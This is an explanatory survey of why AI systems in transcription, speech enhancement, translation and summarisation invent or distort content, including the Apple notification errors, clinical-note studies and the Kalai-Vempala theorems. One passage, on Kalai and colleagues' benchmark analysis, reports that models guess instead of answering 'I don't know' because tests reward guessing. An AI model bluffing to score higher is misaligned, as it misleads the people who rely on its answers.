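Zolkepli reports that people download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, and that vLLM, a common program for running such models, does not offer Whisper's no-speech filter. People who run Whisper in vLLM may therefore see more invented text than tests run with the filter suggest.

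Barański and colleagues suggest deleting phrases that make no sense in a given setting, such as subtitle credits in a doctor's dictation. This is sensible, but it would not catch an invented drug name, which would look plausible in a medical record. A reader would have to check the recording to find that error, and someone who reads only a clinical note summarised from the transcript is even less likely to do so.

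### Why fluent text resembles a sharp image

Blau and Michaeli's theorem applies to Whisper only by analogy, because it concerns how closely a system's outputs as a whole match genuine data, whereas Whisper is trained to predict the next token of each transcript. Whisper's invented sentences are also not realistic in the strict sense, since counting how often "thank you" appears would soon expose them.

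An empty transcript of silence is correct, and a careful transcriber would produce one too. Accuracy and realism therefore agree, so the theorem does not force a recogniser to write text over silence either. The error is closer to that of the image translator that added tumours because its target collection contained too many. In both cases, the training data misrepresented what correct output looks like.

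Realism and faithfulness are harder to reconcile when noise covers part of a word and the speaker may have said either "fifteen" or "fifty". As with the smudge that could hide a 6 or an 8, the recogniser has to guess, and either number looks certain on the page because ordinary words can't show uncertainty the way blur does in an image. A human transcriber can write "inaudible", as the annotators of *HALAS* did for 14% of their examples.

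Software also detects invented text poorly. Barański and colleagues found that a separate language model's score for how natural the text was did a poor job of distinguishing faithful transcripts from invented ones. Their best detector for large-v3, which used the recogniser's internal values, caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged contained some.

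### Cleaner recordings with different words

*Speech enhancement* removes noise from a recording and returns audio instead of text. According to *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Adaptive Code-Space Grounding* (2026), conventional methods generally keep the words but may leave noise or suppress weak speech. Generative methods rebuild badly damaged passages from what they have learned about clean speech, which can override an unclear sound. *AuraSE* (2026) reports that all three main families of generative enhancement can change the words while still sounding fluent, or make the speaker sound like someone else.

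The theorem applies more directly here, because enhancement estimates an original signal from a degraded one, and noise can hide a consonant completely.

In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several early versions of their enhancer on 1,000 clean recordings to which they had added noise and, in some cases, echo. They used one program to rate how natural the results sounded, a speech recogniser to measure word errors, and another program to compare the voices with the originals.

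| Recording | Naturalness | Word error rate | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.44 | 14.35% | 0.77 |
| Enhancer trained to fill in masked sounds | 1.96 | 15.38% | 0.39 |
| Enhancer trained to match features of clean speech | 3.42 | 7.62% | 0.57 |
| Clean original | 3.26 | 2.60% | 1.00 |

The first enhancer made the recordings sound more natural but slightly harder to transcribe correctly. The second nearly halved the word errors, so generative enhancement can recover useful content. But its output scored higher for naturalness than the clean originals, even though it had almost three times as many word errors, and its voices were less like the real speakers than those in the noisy input. The naturalness score of 3.42 does not prove that the output is realistic in the theorem's sense, because output that matched genuine speech should score about the same as genuine speech.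 *ArtiFree* (2025) also warns that automatic scorers that favour naturalness overrate generative output.

Rong and colleagues' complete system also uses finer acoustic detail from the noisy recording to preserve the speaker's voice. *LIFT-SE* (2026) splits the task into two stages, inferring the linguistic content and then producing the sound. The second stage therefore has fixed content to follow, but if the first stage infers the wrong word, the listener will hear that word clearly.

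## Translation: accuracy against natural wording

Translating a German sentence into English differs from enhancing a noisy recording because there is no clean original to recover, only a range of possible translations. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) nevertheless extend Blau and Michaeli's theorem to translation in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They argue that in almost every practical case, a system that is as accurate as possible will not sound perfectly natural.

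### Two separate scores

Let x be the source text, yʳ a human reference translation and y the system's translation. Flamich and colleagues define accuracy as

A = −E[Δ(x, yʳ, y)]

where Δ measures how far the translation departs from the meaning. In the image theorem, Δ compares only the output and the original. They add the source text because many modern translation scores use it. The older scores BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference. Comet, a trained neural network, looks at the source, the reference and the translation together.

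*Naturalness* is their name for realism:

N = −d(Q, R)

Here Q is the distribution of all the system's translations, R is the distribution of ordinary writing in the target language, and d is a divergence. A system is perfectly natural if Q equals R. As with images, naturalness in this sense is a property of all the outputs together, so a single sentence can still be both fully accurate and fluent.

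The *accuracy-naturalness function* A(N) is the highest accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. Like the curve for images, it never rises as N increases. The same kind of proof shows that it is concave, whereas the curve for images is convex because it plots error instead of accuracy.

### "Meine Lehrerin ist nett"

Flamich and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and natural wording with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which describes a female teacher. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but leaves out her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They add that Japanese honorifics express the social relation between speakers, which English could convey in full only with awkward paraphrases.

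Suppose, for example, that half the teachers in the German texts are women, and English writers put "female" before "teacher" 1% of the time. A translator who always preserves the teacher's sex writes "female teacher" in 50% of cases, so the total variation distance from normal English usage is 0.49. To reduce that distance by 0.01, the translator must drop "female" from another 1% of all mentions. Matching English usage exactly would mean omitting the sex of 49 of every 50 women.

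"Female teacher" sounds odd because it keeps information, whereas blur in a photograph appears where information is missing. The natural version is also faithful, since it omits a fact without stating a false one.

Translating in the other direction is riskier. To put "My teacher is nice" into German, a system normally has to choose between "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin". Both are natural, and nothing in the English sentence favours either, much like the smudge that could hide a 6 or an 8. Other sentences may settle the question, for example by calling the teacher "she", but only if the system reads them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading systems still have difficulty with gender in some language pairs. WMT is an annual machine translation conference that runs a competition between systems, and its 2026 programme,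 described in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes a test of whether systems default to male when translating from Turkish.

### What counts as natural English

Blau and Michaeli compare a system's outputs with the distribution of originals. The closest equivalent for translation would be the distribution of human translations. Flamich and colleagues instead prefer texts originally written in the target language, because human translators also produce *translationese*, wording that sounds translated. They also argue that the standard should not depend on the source language. Otherwise, the same English sentence could count as natural when translated from German but unnatural when translated from Japanese.

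Their main argument depends on this independence. Let Q* be the output distribution of the most accurate system. That system is perfectly natural only if R equals Q*. Someone who could choose R after seeing Q* could set the two equal and remove the conflict. If R is independent of Q*, an exact match would be extremely unlikely. This is a good reason to expect some conflict, but it doesn't show how large the conflict is.

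The assumption also brings in differences unrelated to wording. Suppose 10% of German news articles mention Bavaria and only 0.1% of English ones do. An ideal translator's English articles would then mention Bavaria 100 times as often as other English articles do. A perfectly natural system would have to remove it from 99% of the articles that mention it. The same problem arose with the translated brain scans, where the target collection held the wrong share of tumours. Flamich and colleagues let the user choose R and note that different fields need different standards, so a user could pick English articles about similar subjects. But the more closely R matches the subjects of the source texts, the less independent of them it is.

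An appendix proves a version of the result that uses human translations as the standard. It assumes that the source text does not fully determine the human translation, which is nearly always true. As with images, some small change in the data would then break any match between the most accurate system's outputs and the human translations.

Even in this version, accuracy and naturalness need not conflict. Suppose every translation that a competent person might write gets full marks under Δ. A system that reproduced the human translators' mix of wordings would then be perfectly accurate and, by this standard, perfectly natural. The theorem would still hold, but only because other, less natural systems would be equally accurate. Under this standard, accuracy and naturalness conflict only if the measure gives lower scores to some wordings people actually use, as BLEU does when a good translation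 differs from the reference.

### 1,024 translations of every sentence

Nobody can search through all possible translation systems, so Flamich and colleagues approximated the curve:

1. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, write 1,024 German translations of each English source text in the WMT24 test.
2. They scored each candidate's accuracy with chrF or Comet. For naturalness, they used the average log-probability per token that a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, gave to the text.
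3. For each source text, they kept the candidate with the highest value of accuracy + w · naturalness.
4. They repeated this for values of w from 0.0001 to 10,000 and averaged the scores of the chosen translations each time.

Both curves fell and were concave, as the theorem predicts. This only weakly confirms the theorem, because choosing the best weighted sum from a fixed pool gives a curve of this shape for almost any two scores, even unrelated ones. The curves are more useful as a benchmark for real systems.

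The benchmark is optimistic because step 3 uses the reference translation to select a candidate. Suppose a sentence has two equally good translations and the human translator picks one by tossing a coin. A real system can match the reference only half the time, but a procedure that uses the reference can match it every time. However, all the candidates came from one model, so the pool may lack some better translations.

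The naturalness score is also much cruder than the definition. Flamich and colleagues compared the average predictability of each system's German with that of 20,000 entries from a German news collection. Every system's output was less predictable than the news, so they treated more predictable text as more natural. They acknowledge in an appendix that genuine text does not get the best possible score; a system that repeated one bland sentence could score better.

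### Human scores from WMT24

All the systems in the English-German competition fell below the curve, and those that human judges preferred were closer to it. Flamich and colleagues then replaced the automatic scores with human ones based on MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which annotators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. Mistranslations, omissions and additions counted against accuracy, while grammar and punctuation errors and awkward style counted against fluency.

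Accuracy and fluency rose together among weak systems, but among the best systems, the more accurate ones tended to be less fluent, most clearly in translation from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. Flamich and colleagues describe the system entered by the translation company Unbabel as clearly optimised for Comet. It led the automatic rankings and had strong human scores for accuracy, but its fluency suffered. Even so, it was among the winners in eight language pairs, compared with nine for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024).

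Flamich and colleagues highlight the systems that no other system beats on both accuracy and fluency. Of any two systems in such a group, the more accurate must be the less fluent, or it would have beaten the other on both scores. The pattern among the best systems is therefore partly a result of how they were selected. It is more informative that no single system led on both scores. As with the 16 super-resolution algorithms, this could mean that a limit exists or that nobody has yet built a better system.

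They also expect the tradeoff to be mild between close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan, and more severe between distant languages such as German and Japanese. The human scores covered only English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese, so they hardly test this prediction.

In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) measured how often accuracy and fluency scores ranked two systems differently. They compared every pair of systems in five sets of MQM scores from WMT23 and WMT24. In 26% to 33% of the pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. In the rest, the same system was better at both, so most systems could still improve without getting worse at either.

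### How a single score takes sides

WMT's overall MQM score adds the penalties for accuracy and fluency, so the ranking depends mostly on whichever penalty varies more between systems. On average across the five sets, accuracy penalties had about three times the variance of fluency penalties.

Shayegh and colleagues looked at pairs of systems in which one was more accurate and the other more fluent, and counted how often each overall score ranked the more accurate system higher.

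| Score | Preferred the more accurate system |
|---|---|
| Human total (MQM) | 86% |
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 78% |
| BLEU | 71% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B (predictability only) | 38% |

Researchers choose automatic scores by how well they reproduce the human ranking, so the same leaning affects which scores they adopt. To test this, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from existing translations. One used the most accurate available translation of every segment, the next used the second most accurate, and so on. They built a second set the same way for fluency. With the real systems, CometKiwi 22 XXL came first of 13 automatic scores at ordering pairs of systems correctly, and a version of MetricX they had trained came seventh. With the artificial systems, CometKiwi fell to seventh and their MetricX rose to third.

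Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that the artificial systems do not represent real ones. They also point out that nobody knows the true mix of translation systems, so nobody can say which balance would be unbiased. They propose choosing the balance openly and giving the real systems unequal weights to reach it. Their measure of balance is

β = variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of fluency)

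where both variances are taken across systems. Using the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report for English to German, β was about 0.84 in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024. An automatic score that favours fluency would therefore have looked better in 2024 without any change to the score itself. For a sensitive subject such as medicine, an evaluator could set β high on purpose.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

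Automatic and human rankings differed again at WMT25. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic score to choose between them.

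This fits Flamich and colleagues' explanation of Unbabel's result but does not confirm it. Only two language pairs had MQM annotations. For the others, annotators used a simpler scheme that does not separate accuracy from fluency, so the low human scores could reflect problems with either.

Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs, so a human reference is a doubtful standard of perfect accuracy. BLEU and chrF still score translations by how closely they match one.

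*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that judges translations without a reference. It ranked machine translations that people had corrected above translations that people had written from scratch. The paper suggests that the corrected versions may be more polished, or that the model may give higher scores to text that stays close to the structure of the source and lower scores to freer wording. It had no human scores to show which explanation is right. If the second is, training a system to score well with such a judge would encourage translationese.

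Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and naturalness separately, because legal documents and novels need different balances of the two. Developers still often combine them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and pick the better one, judging accuracy and naturalness together. In a test reported in *North Small Translate* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored accuracy and fluency separately, but the final result is the average of the two. A contract translation that scored 90 for accuracy and 70 for fluency would get the same average as one with the scores reversed, although someone about to sign the contract should prefer the more accurate translation.

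## Summaries that state what the source does not

A translator sometimes has to state a fact that the source leaves open, such as whether "my teacher" is a man or a woman, but a summariser can leave that fact out. A summariser also has the whole document, so missing information doesn't force it to guess, and it can copy sentences instead of inventing them. Summaries still contain false statements, so something other than lost information must cause them.

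### Copying and rewording

*Extractive* summarisers copy whole sentences from the source, while *abstractive* ones, such as chatbots, write new sentences. Combining facts from several source sentences into one saves space, but the summariser may connect them wrongly. For example, if an article reports that the council rejected a plan the mayor supported, the summariser may write that the mayor rejected it.

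*FEQA* (2020) found more factual errors in summary sentences that shared less wording with the source, while extractive summaries were largely faithful. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this more directly by gradually forcing models to reword more and having people judge the accuracy of 10,200 summaries. Accuracy generally fell as rewording increased, but how fast it fell depended partly on the training data. Rewording therefore doesn't reduce accuracy by a fixed amount, and a careful editor can reword a paragraph without adding any errors. These results come from much weaker models than today's.

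A summary can mislead even when all its sentences are copied from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) identifies five ways this can happen, most of them involving lost context. Suppose an article reads: "The minister spoke on Monday. Police then questioned a banker. He resigned on Friday." A summary made of the first and last sentences implies that the minister resigned. A summary can also mislead by omission, for example by copying "the drug halved deaths" but leaving out the next sentence, about a larger trial that found no effect.

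### Reference summaries with facts from elsewhere

Researchers used to train most summarisers on pairs of articles and human summaries. In XSum, a popular collection of 226,711 BBC articles, the opening sentence of each article serves as the summary, and the model receives only the rest. Journalists often put facts in the opening sentence that they don't repeat, so the "correct" summary could contain a name or date missing from the text the model received.

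Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators check summaries of 500 of these articles. They found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from each of four models. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the models' additions were false. One model, summarizing an article about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

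Training on summaries that state facts missing from their source articles teaches a model to invent such facts. Suppose 100 articles about elections don't give the year, but 60 of the reference summaries do because the journalist knew it. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to the words in the reference summaries, so the best fit is to write a year 60% of the time, even though the model has to guess which year.

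The guessing game shows the same conflict. Suppose a judge sees an article with a summary equally likely to come from a journalist or from a system that never adds anything. The judge can be right about 88% of the time by answering "journalist" when the summary contains an unsupported fact and "system" otherwise. To fool this judge, the system must add unsupported facts as often as journalists do. The image translator that learned from too many tumours had a similar problem, because its training also rewarded resemblance to the wrong examples.

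Removing the opening sentence also turned summarising into a kind of reconstruction. A model that tries to recover that sentence lacks information it needs, so Blau and Michaeli's theorem can apply. But a reader who wants a summary of the remaining text does not need the missing sentence.

Flawed references don't explain every error. Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misrepresented something that was in the article, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries.

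The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with the reference, so unsupported facts that appear in both can raise the score. Its correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was at most 0.20. A program that estimates whether the article implies the summary reached 0.43. When Maynez and colleagues used this program to choose among the four models' summaries, the share of faithful ones rose from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%, while the ROUGE score fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that a system could score well with this program by copying the article's first sentence.

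### False headlines under the BBC's logo

In late 2024 Apple offered iPhone users a feature that used a language model to summarize their notifications. One alert with the BBC's logo falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes two more false alerts under the same logo. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet been played, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

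According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained in December and Apple did not respond until January. Apple first promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics.

Willison (2024) describes another error, in which the feature shortened a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". The length limit did not force this mistake, because "Netanyahu warrant" is true and one character shorter. As Willison understood it, the summaries came from a small model with three billion parameters that ran on the phone. A larger model might have made fewer such errors, but it would probably have required sending people's notifications to a server.

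The theorem doesn't explain this error either, because the word "warrant" was in the headline. The alerts resembled the crisp but wrong digits from the learned image codec, because nothing in the alerts' wording or layout gave readers reason to doubt them. The BBC's logo made them more convincing.

Pearl (2026) reports in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* that Apple's AI news summaries are back with a big red warning. Such a label is a general caution and doesn't show which words are unreliable, whereas blur in a photograph shows which parts are.

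### Inventions and omissions in doctors' notes

Software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note usually works in two steps. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, which may contain errors, and a language model summarises it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested the second step. They generated 450 notes by summarising transcripts of 25 mock consultations with family doctors in 18 different ways each.

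Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| Error | Sentences checked | Errors found | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

These percentages understate how common the errors would seem to a doctor. Notes averaged 29 sentences, so if inventions occurred independently, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The omission rate is calculated over every sentence of the conversation, including small talk that no note should mention, so the share of medically relevant sentences lost must be higher. There were more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions, and a doctor who reads only the note cannot see what is missing.

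Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain at least one error and four omissions each. The AI notes in their own study averaged 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions, but the two studies may not have counted errors in the same way.

The instructions made a large difference. One version included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and had to be completely accurate. A later version dropped that warning, gave a more detailed template and told the model to write "unknown" where a patient's problem had no stated status. Major inventions fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. In another version, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, which resulted in 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. Each version was tested on only 25 consultations, so chance could explain the fall from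 four inventions to one, but almost certainly not the rise to 25.

Asgari and colleagues work for Tortus AI, which provides this kind of software. Their overall rates also combine results from good and bad versions, so the rates don't describe any particular product.

Published rates of invention range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries. Some of this range must come from the choice of unit, since the same errors can appear in 1.47% of sentences and 35% of notes. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their systems on data from elsewhere. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined two older models' summaries of 100 emergency visits. The summaries contained both inventions and omissions, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on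 average.

A doctor can't find these errors by judging how well a note is written. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, even though the notes can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's care.

### When "did" becomes "does"

A summary can also go beyond its source without inventing a name or an event. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries of scientific papers by ten language models. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

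1. A claim about a particular group becomes a claim about a whole category.
2. A result in the past tense becomes a general truth in the present tense.
3. A description of a result becomes advice to act on it.

One paper concluded that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. A model summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

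Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, first when the prompt was a simple request and then when it included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
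| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction backfired for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They suggest that the general tendency could arise because people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements, but they did not test this. Reducing the output's randomness to the lowest setting made the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower than at a typical setting.

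The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by three of the models as in those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers medical papers. The experts write for other doctors, so a comparison with press officers might have shown a smaller difference.

Two researchers classified the texts, and a third classified 100 of them without knowing who or what had written each one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply the categories consistently but not that every broad conclusion is a mistake. For example, one paper found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and the summary put this in the present tense, which many readers would accept as normal English. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements can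 be justified, but they treat the source's wording as the standard and don't judge whether the evidence would support a broader claim.

This is the closest parallel in summaries to the German teacher whose sex is lost in natural English. Exact scientific conclusions sound stiff because they contain so many limits, and removing those limits makes them read more naturally. The translation only left out a fact, but a summary without the limits also makes a stronger claim than the paper did. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

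### Error rates, and the programs that measure them

The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard for which models summarise supplied texts and a program checks the summaries for unsupported statements. Vectara introduced a harder set of documents in 2025. *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post by Intelligibberish, lists error rates from March 2026 of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

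Measured rates of invention in summaries depend on the program that checks them. Suppose 2% of summaries contain an invention, and the checker catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. The measured rate will be 6.5%, and most of the flagged summaries will be faithful. A gap of 0.2 points between two models would then be very weak evidence that one produces fewer inventions than the other.

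Researchers at Vectara acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that automatic checkers still struggle to find invented statements. Their newer method, FaithJudge, shows a language model several summaries of a text in which people have marked the errors, then asks it to judge a new summary of that text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that, on summaries from ten models, FaithJudge agreed with human labels much better than checkers without such examples did. The method needs human labels for every source text, so it works for a fixed test but not for a document that a user has just uploaded.

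*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) found much lower rates of unsupported findings when models searched databases and reported what they had learned. On average, 4.08% of the findings from Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not follow from the data, compared with 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the models tested had none. But the test counted only findings that were true but unsupported, like the year a journalist adds from memory. Still, the results suggest that recent models can mostly follow an instruction to use only the supplied data.

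### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that certain language models must state falsehoods. The theorem concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training data contains only true statements and that the model writes without a question or document to respond to.

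Suppose the training data contains 1,000 reports of lunches, and 200 of these lunches appear only once.

1. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next true report will be new. This is the *Good-Turing estimate*, here 20%.
2. A *calibrated* model's probabilities match the frequencies of real text. It must therefore report lunches that were not in its training data at least about 20% of the time.
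3. The model can't tell which of the unseen lunches really happened, and there are vastly more false ones than true ones.
4. Nearly all of that 20% therefore consists of falsehoods.

With probability at least 99%, the bound is

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for large training sets and facts of this kind. This version assumes that, as far as the training data shows, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

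Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain why a model would invent things that appear many times in its training data. They expect the titles of most published articles to appear that often, so made-up references need another explanation. Arithmetic errors do too, because arithmetic follows rules.

The result resembles the one for images because a model can avoid the errors by giving up realism. If it only repeated lunches from its training data, it would never be wrong, but a judge would notice that it never mentioned a new one. Miscalibration is a total variation distance, which also determines the best judge's success rate. Each percentage point of miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of falsehoods by one point, so the boundary is a straight line, as it was for the smudged digit.

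The conflict has a different cause in each theorem. In Blau and Michaeli's, the input has lost information, so the conflict remains even if the system knows the exact probabilities. In the language theorem, the conflict comes from having only a limited sample of text. A model that knew the true distribution of text would be perfectly realistic and never state a falsehood.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training can change this. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything, but it is not calibrated in the sense the result requires. Kalai and colleagues partly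 blame tests for the errors that remain. Of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that guessed would score higher.

Their more general bound is

error rate ≥ 2 · (rate of confusing valid and false answers) − small terms − miscalibration

The test for confusion sorts an equal mix of valid and false answers by how probable the model considers each one. For an unknown birthday, the model can do little better than chance, so the bound is large. If the model confuses only 1% of answers, the bound is at most 2%.

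The source document contains the evidence needed to tell a summary's valid statements from its false ones. Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical reason why summaries must contain false statements, because a system that can check a summary against its source can discard the bad ones. A reliable checker is difficult to build, however, and it is a separate question how much a system can guarantee by removing claims that fail the check. Removing claims also does not correct omissions.

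A model can still fail when the evidence is in its input. The language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". A later model from the same company, trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

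## What faithfulness guarantees can promise

A summariser with a reliable checker could discard every sentence that the source doesn't support, but someone looking at a sharpened image of a number plate has no sharp original to check it against. Several methods can provide some assurance in both cases. They differ in what they guarantee, what they assume and where they fail.

### Keeping the original, or at least the measurements

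The strongest possible guarantee is exact recovery. A compressor has the original, so it can store the difference between the original and its reconstruction, as soft pattern matching does for each character in JBIG2. The decoder uses the difference to correct the reconstruction and recover the original, whatever mistakes the model made.

The corrections to a good model's output take little space to store. Suppose a decoder guesses 99% of the digits on a page correctly, and its mistakes are spread evenly across the nine wrong digits. Storing the corrections takes about 0.11 bits per digit, compared with 3.3 bits for storing every digit outright.

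A faithfulness guarantee covers only what happens after the program receives its input, so an exact copy of a blurred photograph is still blurred. It also assumes that the software works as designed. A security camera frame or a fast MRI scan has no complete original, so nobody can store the difference between the original and the reconstruction. For transcripts and summaries, the nearest equivalent is to keep the recording or document and link each sentence to the passage it came from. This lets a reader find errors but doesn't prevent them.

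A system can guarantee that its output agrees with the measurements even without the original image. The software applies the known blur, or the scanner's measurement operator, to its output and compares the result with the real data. This assumes that the designers know how the data were produced. If the patient moved during the scan, for example, the correct image may fail the check.

The check also does not constrain the null space, so the two-pixel images with and without a lesion both pass. Noise weakens the check further, because the check has to tolerate small mismatches. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a method for creating artificial hallucinations to test image restoration software, and it sorts false details by their relation to the measurement operator.

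### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's errors on past cases to set a margin of error for new cases. It works with any model, even one whose own probabilities are wrong.

Suppose software measures the length of tumours on fast scans, and its developers have 999 patients who also had a complete scan.

1. The developers run the software on all 999 fast scans. For each patient, they record how many millimetres the result differs from the length on the complete scan. This difference is the patient's *score*.
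2. They choose an error allowance α, here 10%.
3. They sort the n scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose it is 3 mm.
4. For a new patient, the software reports a range that extends 3 mm either side of its measurement. If it measures 12 mm, the range is 9 to 15 mm.

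If the new patient is like the other 999, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted. So it has a 90% probability of being among the 900 smallest, and in those cases the range contains the true length. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general result that the probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

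The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. A new type of scanner or a hospital with different patients can break this assumption. The method also needs enough cases. With eight patients and a 10% allowance, the formula requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin is wide enough.

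### Ninety percent overall, 14% for a rare tumour

The guarantee holds on average over similar cases. Suppose 95% of patients have a common kind of tumour and 5% have a rare kind. If the software's range contains the true length for 94% of the common tumours and only 14% of the rare ones, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee, but the guarantee is almost worthless to a patient with the rare kind.

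Developers can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs at least nine cases for a 10% allowance and 99 for 1%. That many cases may be hard to find for a rare disease. The doctor must also know which group the patient belongs to, and that may be what the scan was supposed to show.

Digits have the same problem. If one printed digit in ten is a 9, a system that reads every 9 as a 4 and every other digit correctly is right 90% of the time. But a reader can't assume that a particular 4 in its output has a 90% chance of being correct.

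### Why a range for each pixel does not certify a digit

Conformal methods for images often give each pixel a range of possible brightness values. The number plate picture described earlier has 80,000 pixels, of which about 400 form the middle bar that distinguishes an 8 from a 0. A 90% guarantee for each pixel allows 8,000 pixels, on average, to fall outside their ranges, and those could include the whole bar.

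Even if every pixel's range contains the true value, the ranges may not show which digit is correct. If the picture is consistent with both 0 and 8, each pixel in the middle bar of the 8 needs a range from light to dark to cover both possibilities. Both digits fit these ranges, but so does a bar with random speckles. The bar must be either all dark or all light, and separate ranges cannot express that its pixels change together.

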